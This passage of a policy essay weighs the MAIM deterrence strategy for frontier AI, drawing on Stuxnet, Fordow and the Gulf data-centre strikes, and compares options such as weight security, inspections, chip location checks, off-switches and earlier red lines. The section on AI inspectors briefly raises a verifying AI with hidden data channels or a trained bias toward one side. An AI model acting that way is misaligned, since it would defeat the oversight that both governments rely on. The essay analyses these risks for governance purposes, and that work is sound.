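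In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't prove it. They found no confirmation that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to target, and up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway.

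In his critique for MIRI, Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That figure is about right as a share of all installed centrifuges. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, lists 3,936 centrifuges processing uranium on 2 November 2009 and another 4,756 installed. A thousand affected centrifuges would be 11.5% of the total of 8,692.

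"Could have" is more doubtful, because many of the installed machines were not yet in use. Only 36 cascades, or 5,904 centrifuges, were processing uranium or standing ready under vacuum. A thousand centrifuges is 17% of those. Most of the visible trouble was in a single module of 2,952 machines, where a thousand would be about a third. Stuxnet may therefore have damaged much more than 11% of the machines in the parts of the plant it affected, though Abecassis is still right that it missed most of the plant.

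Analysts disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cites a *New York Times* report that the worm significantly disrupted and delayed it. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet caused at best "a temporary slow-down". *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance.

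Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In a follow-up report that the Iran Times quotes, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but didn't delay the build-up of uranium. In August 2010, six of the damaged module's 18 cascades were still out of action. The institute also thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. With 9,000 installed, 1,000 lost to ordinary breakage and 1,000 lost to Stuxnet, Iran would have materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more, so the loss to Stuxnet could have mattered more later.

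The same question would arise with an AI project. Sabotage that destroyed a tenth of a laboratory's chips might not delay its next model if the laboratory moved its most important work to the surviving chips. None of these accounts establishes that Stuxnet delayed Iran's supply of enriched uranium by the six months that Delaney's forecast requires.

### Fordow came before the attack

Iran began building its protected enrichment plant at Fordow before Stuxnet was released, so the plant is not evidence that covert sabotage, one of MAIM's milder methods, provokes the hardening that defeats it. Iran told the IAEA about the plant, which is inside a mountain near Qom, on 21 September 2009. Four days later, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. Iran said construction started in the second half of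 2007, while the IAEA had satellite images of building work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. World Politics Review dates the release of Stuxnet to June 2009, at least a year and a half after the start date Iran gave.

Iran gave a different reason. It told the IAEA that Natanz was among the sites threatened with military attack, and that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so enrichment could continue after an attack. By Iran's account, the threat of bombing led to the hardening.

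The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argues that Fordow was too small to serve as the reserve Iran described and was probably one of many similar sites. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which made it roughly the size of one Natanz module. A state that wanted to make bomb material in secret would also have had reason to build underground, but neither a reserve nor a secret plant would be a response to hacking.

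A buried site can be well protected against bombs and still be vulnerable to spies, as Fordow evidently was. Several governments gave the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, and inspectors found that the information matched the plant.

### Did hardening bring on the strikes?

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign of Iran, which the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the enrichment plants they bombed as destroyed or badly damaged. This seems to fit what critics of hardening would predict, because Iran protected its programme, covert sabotage failed to stop it, and its enemies then bombed it.

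Some evidence supports that reading. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which too much of its programme would be safe from Israeli attack. Fordow was the main reason for his concern, so the plant gave Israel a deadline and a motive to strike early, much as a half-finished underground data centre might for a rival.

But Israel let that deadline pass, and the bombing came nearly sixteen years after Fordow's existence became public. Much else had changed by then. The United States had abandoned a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, and Iran had begun enriching uranium much closer to weapons grade. In 2024 Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally Iran relied on to retaliate.

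Covert sabotage also remained possible. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes later blasts at Natanz as another covert attack, and Iranian officials eventually admitted that the blasts had damaged centrifuges. Leaving a site unprotected does not prevent bombing, either. Israel destroyed above-ground reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

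Lindsay's explanation fits the dates better. He argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning fear of retaliation rules out open force. When Iran's ability to retaliate collapsed, open force became less risky. In the earlier decision model, a rival facing a harm of 100 would switch to a strike once the harm from escalation fell below 25, even if covert sabotage still worked 60% of the time.

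Fordow probably made a strike more tempting, but Iran's weakness better explains the timing. The plant's depth also limited who could attack it. Israel had no bomb heavy enough to reach it reliably, so the United States used its largest bunker-penetrating bombs. Burying an AI project might similarly put it beyond the reach of Russia or Iran but not of the United States.

The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026, according to Reuters, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) describes it as underground. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, so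 nobody outside the country can reliably measure how long the strikes delayed the programme. A state that bombs a rival's AI project should expect the rival to hide the next one better and stop cooperating with any existing inspections.

### What the Gulf attacks disabled

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best evidence of how physical attacks affect computing. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, calls them the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, which implies there was no comparable case in 2025.

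Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attacks knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so backup plans that assumed one failure at a time didn't work. The drones damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from the firefighting caused more damage.

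Repairs have been slow. On 30 April, Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that Amazon expected several more months of work. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site. By mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, the Bahrain region was still offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had given up on recovering data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones.

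Most customers were luckier. Amazon said they had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

Even with a spare copy of its weights, an AI laboratory would recover less easily from a strike on its data centre than a bank would. A bank's software can run on a small part of almost any large data centre, but few sites have enough connected chips for a frontier training run. Striking one of those sites could therefore delay an AI project for longer than the Gulf attacks delayed most of Amazon's customers.

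The attacks may also have delayed projects they didn't damage. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that Iran had tried and failed to make people hesitate to build AI infrastructure in the Gulf. By September that looked less certain. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware. If fear of attack is the reason, a few drones have delayed a gigawatt of planned computing power.

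Hardening came after the strikes and didn't provoke them, because none of these data centres had been hardened against attack beforehand. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* puts the cost of extra walls and server protection at about 5 to 7%. Bunkers cost much more, at over $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Even so, TRENDS Research & Advisory describes a shift in the Emirates towards underground and reinforced sites.

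In Iran's account of Fordow, too, the digging came after the threat. That order is awkward for MAIM, which needs states to believe in the threat of a missile strike but also calls for them to leave their data centres unprotected. The more seriously owners take the threat, the more willing they will be to pay for protection.

### How far the cases carry over

Frontier AI projects differ from all of these cases in at least one important way.

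| Case | Who owned what was exposed | Could others copy the product? | Could the victim answer with an assured second strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Governments controlled the missiles and defences | No, each warhead had to be built | Yes, on both sides |
| Iran's enrichment plants | The Iranian state | Designs yes, enriched uranium no | No |
| Gulf data centres | A private company | Yes, customers restored their files elsewhere | No |
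| Frontier AI projects in the US and China | Mostly private companies | Yes, whoever has enough chips can run copied weights | With nuclear weapons, but not with the AI project |

Private ownership of data centres makes an agreement like the ABM Treaty harder to keep. No company was going to build missile interceptors on its own, so the two governments only had to restrain themselves. Data centre owners want to keep their customers and protect their investments. A government that wanted data centres to stay vulnerable would have to forbid the owners to protect them, or at least refuse to help.

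Copying matters most for weight security. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment company in the 1970s. Iran later obtained a Pakistani model through his smuggling network, renamed it and made it its standard centrifuge. One theft by a state's agent thus gave the designs to countries that could never have stolen them themselves. Stolen weights could spread the same way, and faster. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and didn't start its main plant until 2007, whereas someone who received a copied model could run it as soon as they had the chips.

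Iran had no nuclear weapons, so bombing Fordow was far less dangerous than bombing a data centre in Texas would be for China. The Iranian case therefore probably overstates how readily one superpower would strike another. The ABM Treaty probably overstates how readily superpowers would accept vulnerability. Both sides could accept it in 1972 mainly because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. AI projects provide no equivalent second strike. A state that lost its project to early sabotage could still retaliate with hackers and missiles, but it might lose that ability if its rival completed a superintelligence that could find submarines or stop missiles.

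## Choose how to reconcile the two recommendations

A government that can't fully follow both recommendations has at least five options. It can limit its laboratories' security, or secure the weights and rely on threats to the buildings and supplies around them. It can arrange inspections so that rivals no longer need spies, or move the red line to an earlier, more visible stage. Or it can abandon MAIM and defend its projects as well as it can. It can combine some of these options, and it may be able to use one for a few years until another is ready.

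### Cap security below the top level

The first option is to follow Delaney's advice and forgo SL5 so that rivals can still spy and hack. A government that does this accepts that a determined superpower can probably steal the weights.

His review also suggests that accepting theft could make sabotage less likely, because a rival that can keep stealing models deep into an intelligence recursion may never fall far enough behind to need it. But stolen models are of little use without chips, and American policy is to deny China the best ones. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that leaves its weights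 within China's reach while cutting off the chips risks theft and does little to reassure China that it can keep up.

Delaney doesn't say who would enforce the cap. For now, a government could probably enforce it by withholding help, since RAND expects laboratories to need the national security community's help to reach SL5. Withholding help stops working if AI makes good security cheap. The government would then have to forbid a company from protecting its most valuable property, and take responsibility for that decision after a theft.

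The cap can reassure China only if China knows about it. Announcing it publicly would reveal to every thief which defences to expect, so the US government would do better to tell China privately. But China could hardly confirm the cap without breaking in. An American cap also does nothing to keep Chinese laboratories open to American sabotage, so deterrence would not be mutual unless China adopted its own version of Delaney's advice.

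All this assumes that some level of security still keeps rogue actors out but lets a superpower in. If no such level exists, the clearest evidence would be terrorists obtaining a frontier model, which would come far too late. An earlier sign would be laboratories voluntarily exceeding the cap. Another would be a rival's armed forces openly preparing to strike data centres, which would suggest that its hackers no longer expected to get in.

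### Secure the weights and leave the sites exposed

A laboratory can make its weights nearly impossible to copy and still occupy an ordinary building that runs on the public grid and needs regular deliveries of chips. None of the strategies compared earlier recommends securing the weights while leaving the facility exposed, but Hendrycks and Khoja make most of the case for it when they say that data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and that chip supply chains are fragile. The closest precedent is the ABM Treaty, under which two rivals stayed vulnerable to attack and kept their secrets.

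This option gives up most of the quiet attacks, leaving open cyberattacks on power and cooling, interruption of the chip supply, and missiles. A drafter who chooses it should therefore try to make an open attack less deadly. Delaney wants data centres located away from people and from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney mention agreeing to make AI infrastructure more specialised. They don't elaborate, but an attack on a campus that only trains models would harm fewer bystanders than Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centres, which disrupted banks. Companies would resist specialisation because they save money by using the same chips to train models and serve customers.

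Interrupting the chip supply is the mildest of the remaining threats, but the United States is much more able to do it than China. The United States can refuse export licences. AsiaOne quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. China could withhold some raw materials, but to cut off finished chips it would have to interfere with Taiwan, which is central to their production, and that alone could start a war. The American advantage may not last, since Chinese companies are ordering few H200s while they try to build their own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind.

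An embargo also works slowly. After one year of embargo, a project that had planned to double its chips every year would have half as many as planned, and it could keep using the chips it already had.

This option works only if a rival can recognise a breakout from outside evidence in time to act, and if its threat to attack openly is credible enough that it never has to carry it out. Permits for underground sites, air defences around campuses, or training spread over dozens of small buildings would show that the projects were ceasing to be vulnerable to attack. If a rival recognised a breakout and did nothing, its threat would prove to have been empty.

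### Replace spying with inspection

The third option is to secure the weights and move from the MAIM tools that states use alone to those they use together, a distinction Hendrycks and colleagues draw. A state acting alone learns about a rival's project by spying and stops it by sabotage. States acting together could instead use verification to learn about a project and a joint off-switch to stop it.

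Chip location checks are the most advanced of these. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so he can't make a distant chip look near unless he extracts its secret key and answers from closer to the server.

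Developers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100 chips. The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would let exporters use facility inspections, company attestations or signals like these. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it.

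The bill would keep chips out of China, but China wouldn't learn from it how many chips American companies own. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust replies signed with an American manufacturer's keys. Location checks could support MAIM only if each side had timing servers and keys that the other accepted.

Hendrycks has recommended tamper-evident cameras for data centres, where they would record people adding, removing or rewiring chips. Each camera sits in a sealed housing that shows whether anyone has opened it, and it signs its pictures so that nobody can substitute old ones. The IAEA has used sealed cameras in nuclear plants for decades. The remaining obstacle is mostly political, because neither superpower has publicly agreed to host such a camera in an AI data centre.

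Location checks and cameras reveal little that a laboratory needs to hide. They also can't show what the chips are computing.

### Why an inspection can reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why going further is difficult. States could save a great deal by agreeing not to build weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a weapons programme to prove compliance without revealing so much that the state becomes less safe. If detecting cheating takes more transparency than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement. They trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

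To tell whether AI systems are running a laboratory's research, an inspector would want to see the experiments, the code and how the laboratory divides its chips among projects. A competitor could learn how to build the model from the same material. The inspector would also learn where the site is easiest to attack. That usually makes a state refuse inspection, but a state that accepts MAIM has already agreed to be open to attack. So the military risk in Coe and Vaynman's problem should be smaller here than in ordinary arms control, and the risk to technical secrets larger. The state with the better AI has more to lose by showing it, so at present American companies have the stronger reason to refuse.

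The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would read code and commands on site but report only whether the project complied. Human inspectors can't do this as well, because they might remember or let slip what they saw. Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a year of weekly verdicts would carry at most 52 bits, far too few to get out the weights of a two-terabyte model, which contains about 16 trillion.

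The danger would come from the inspecting machine, because it would have read everything. Both governments would have to be sure that it had no hidden way to send data and that nobody had trained it to favour one side. They would also have to plan for mistakes. If the machine checked 20 sites every week and wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its checks, it would raise about ten false alarms a year. The inspection regime wouldn't last long if the governments responded to each alarm with sabotage.

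In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible". By mid-2026, simpler related systems existed as pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering company that builds these tools, describes a pilot "recomputation" system on one rack of Nvidia chips. In such a system, a device on the network cables records the traffic, the laboratory declares what it was computing, and a trusted machine reruns a sample to check whether the results match. If 1% of the work differs from the declaration, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching some of it, as long as the device records all the traffic.

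A startup called Lucid Computing is running a tougher trial, according to Amodo. It has fitted racks of servers in a research cluster with verification equipment, and a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is the right way to test a device that a government might one day rely on in a decision about war. But the trial covers only a few racks, and a frontier training site has more than 100,000 chips.

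Governments also have to choose what to verify. One claim on Amodo's list is that a group of chips is only running models, not training them. Verifying this would help enforce a limit on training, but it would miss much of an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems run continuously as researchers. Another claim is that a laboratory's research is using one particular model that has passed certain tests. This is more relevant to a recursion, but someone would still have to decide which tests show that a model is safe to use as a researcher.

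*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that the available verification methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. Hendrycks and Khoja had called the early work promising a year before, and both descriptions seem fair.

### Joint off-switches and enforcement

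Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches but don't describe a design. One possibility is a chip that stops working unless its permission is renewed every few days. It is hard to decide who should give that permission. If either government can stop the chips alone, each can shut down the other's AI industry over a trade dispute. If both have to agree to a shutdown, the government that breaks the rules will refuse. A neutral body might hold the deciding key, but both superpowers would have to trust that body and keep hackers out of it.

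Off-switches are the least ready of the joint tools, and they face political opposition in the United States. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, describes a version of the Chip Security Act in which officials would study ways to throttle chips and might later require them. But the bill also says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its chips, and *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's own organisation, replies "Neither do we." The fund was discussing devices that one government would impose on exported chips. A switch negotiated by two governments would be different, but the fund would still find it awkward to campaign for one after saying it didn't want kill switches.

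Without an off-switch, verification can reveal that a rival has broken the rules but can't stop the violation. If good security also prevents covert sabotage, the state that detects the violation can respond only with sanctions, embargoes or open attacks. The third option therefore depends on the second, because inspections replace spying but enforcement still requires sites that are exposed to attack. Letting companies bury their data centres would remove the penalty for failing an inspection.

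The option is failing if a host delays inspectors when they most want to enter, if a test team finds a way to bypass the equipment and nobody can fix the flaw, or if both governments leave alarms unanswered to avoid a crisis.

### Draw the red line at chips and large data centres

In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis proposes an earlier red line, at advanced chips or large data centres. This line would make weight security almost irrelevant to deterrence, because rivals could count a laboratory's buildings by satellite even if it adopted SL5 in full.

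The main advantage is the extra time. If a large data centre takes two years to build, a rival could spend six months noticing it and six more arguing about it at home and abroad, and still have a year to act. It could also act while the building is unfinished and has few people in it. A government with that much time can use embargoes and negotiation, whereas one facing a six-month breakout might feel forced to attack.

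This approach would delay some of AI's other benefits. Abecassis also suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits that do come. A state that gave up its largest data centres would presumably want something in return.

By November 2025 the idea had become a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a group of states that would limit the size of training runs and curb dangerous research, while still letting people use today's safe applications. Since the parties don't trust each other, verification is central to the plan.

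Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss moratoriums in general, arguing that armed forces want the very capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that treaties without verification or force behind them will fail. The second objection applies more to the voluntary pauses they had in mind than to the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which centres on verification. A state could also back a limit on data centres with the same threats that MAIM uses. The first objection is harder to answer. In November Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that thinks this way will not readily agree to equal limits.

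Existing chips are a bigger difficulty. Companies have kept building since Abecassis wrote in April 2025. METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, so a laboratory may be able to start an intelligence recursion with chips it already has. In that case, a ban on new sites would come too late. States would also have to limit how companies use their existing sites, and because satellites can't monitor that use, most of the inspection problem would return.

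The proposal would be failing if a model trained within the limit performed as well as one that had needed several times as much computing power a year earlier. It would also be failing if the limit applied to only one side. American export controls restrict China's chips but not American ones, so they are not an early version of this proposal.

### Harden everything and threaten retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe, without endorsing, an alternative in which the United States would harden and hide its projects and threaten massive retaliation. They note that this keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory. A commenter on their essay calls the retaliation threat "effective hardening" and finds it plausible but destabilising.

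This option is the easiest to combine with weight security. Its two defences, security and the threat of retaliation, also make up for each other's weaknesses. Good security has to stop covert sabotage, because nobody would believe a threat of massive retaliation for one spoiled training run, especially if the victim couldn't prove who had spoiled it. Buildings are hard to protect against missiles, so the threat of retaliation has to deter missile strikes. Even buried or scattered data centres would still be vulnerable. Delaney points out that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage the power grid and computers across the United States and set AI back by years, and that the country probably couldn't intercept every warhead.

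A frightened China might still attack, so Delaney advises people who favour a race to look for promises that would calm it. One idea he mentions is to adopt rules that forbid American AI models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build an AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits, or that any promise made before it gained dominance would bind it afterwards. China would also have to check the rules inside a model whose owner was hiding its progress. Concealment therefore makes reassurance harder, and it would also conflict with OpenAI's current practice of publishing progress figures.

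This option offers no protection against loss of control except the hope that the winner will manage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk lower. A government that chooses to race should state its own figure for losing control of AI. If it can't, or if its own scientists don't agree that the risk is below that figure, the plan has already failed. It would also be a bad sign if a rival hardened its sites and dispersed its chips too, because neither side could then see how far the other had got. Another would be a small act of sabotage that went unpunished, because it would invite a larger one.

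### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Inspections need an agreement, and the United States and China agreed on several things about AI in 2026. Their talks on AI came out of the May summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing formally announced the talks, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

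That summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses only "AI". The difference is trivial, but governments that can't publish the same name for the technology will find it hard to agree on a definition of an intelligence recursion.

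On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work.

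None of these terms provides for inspection. The pledge about humans concerns how armed forces use AI, while MAIM concerns how companies develop it, and outsiders couldn't easily check whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's proposal. The incident channel is more useful. A government could use it to ask about alarming signs at a rival's data centre before acting, or to ask whether a failure in its own cooling system was an attack. But a rival in the middle of a breakout would give a reassuring answer, and without inspections nobody could tell whether it was honest.

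Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. That may be the most the two governments can manage soon. It would make accidents less likely, but it would not replace either government's spies. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which should come first?

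Security may well arrive before verification. Anthropic aims to complete a major security upgrade by July 2027, and the target in the SL5 draft is 2028 or 2029. In mid-2026, verification was still at the scale of a few racks. Even location checks have no firm date. Under bill text from the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, officials would have up to a year after enactment to issue a final rule on chip security. In early December congressional leaders cleared three chip-export bills for the annual defence bill, but the main measure, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, would ban sales of better chips to China for at least 18 months.

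A rival could therefore face a year or more in which its spies can't get in and no inspectors have replaced them. If an intelligence recursion is also most likely around then, this is the worst arrangement, and it can happen without anyone choosing it.

Waiting to improve security also prolongs the risk of theft. Suppose that rogue actors have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from today's laboratories and a 1% chance once security is excellent. Delaying the improvement by two years then raises the risk of theft over that period from about 2% to about 10%. A government should wait only if it considers the danger of war that the blind period would add worse than this added risk of theft.

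A deterrence strategy can partly avoid choosing between secure weights and projects that rivals can sabotage by putting security measures in the right order. Laboratories can limit outgoing data at once, which protects the weights and still lets a rival observe most of what it can now. Full isolation, which would hide the most from a rival, could wait until some form of inspection works. In the meantime, laboratories could prepare for isolation without switching it on, and could let outsiders such as METR report regularly on how much AI is speeding up their research. Both governments would have to delay full isolation, and neither has offered to.

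Research on verification should start now under any of the five options. Delaney recommends it to people on both sides of his argument because it keeps a pause possible. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence can provide one. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. No sabotage of a data centre prompted the request, which counts a little against Hendrycks and Khoja, though asking for tools is much easier than admitting Chinese inspectors.

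### Matching the choice to beliefs

Delaney values a successful MAIM regime and an unopposed American race in the same way, multiplying the chance of solving the problem of controlling superintelligence by how good the resulting future would be. The MAIM regime would give extra time to solve the problem and lead to a future shared with China, while the race would lead to American dominance without that extra time.

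Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks the extra time would raise the chance of keeping control from 50% to 80%, and values the shared future at 0.8 and the American one at 1. A successful MAIM regime is then worth 0.64 and the race 0.5. If a nuclear war is worth 0, this person should prefer MAIM as long as its chance of causing one is below about 22%. If they instead thought the extra time would raise the chance of control only from 75% to 80%, MAIM would still be worth 0.64 but the race would be worth 0.75, and they should prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war. The race may also start a war, which Delaney's simple comparison leaves out.

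| Option | Belief about theft | Belief about war | Belief about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap security below SL5 | Theft by a superpower is tolerable, and weaker thieves can't get past SL3 or SL4 | Covert sabotage is much less likely than missiles to start one | Delays from sabotage would buy useful time |
| Secure the weights, expose the sites | Theft by anyone is unacceptable | The threat of an open attack will deter, so nobody will have to carry it out | The danger will be visible from outside before it is too late |
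| Replace spying with inspection | Theft is unacceptable, and inspectors can work without learning secrets | Mistaken attacks are the main danger | Inspectors can recognise dangerous research when they see it |
| Draw an earlier red line | Having fewer dangerous models matters more than guarding each one | Early enforcement is safer than a late crisis | It is likely enough to justify giving up some benefits of AI |
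| Harden and threaten retaliation | Theft by a rival superpower is the main danger | Fear of retaliation will prevent attacks | It is unlikely, or extra time would not help |
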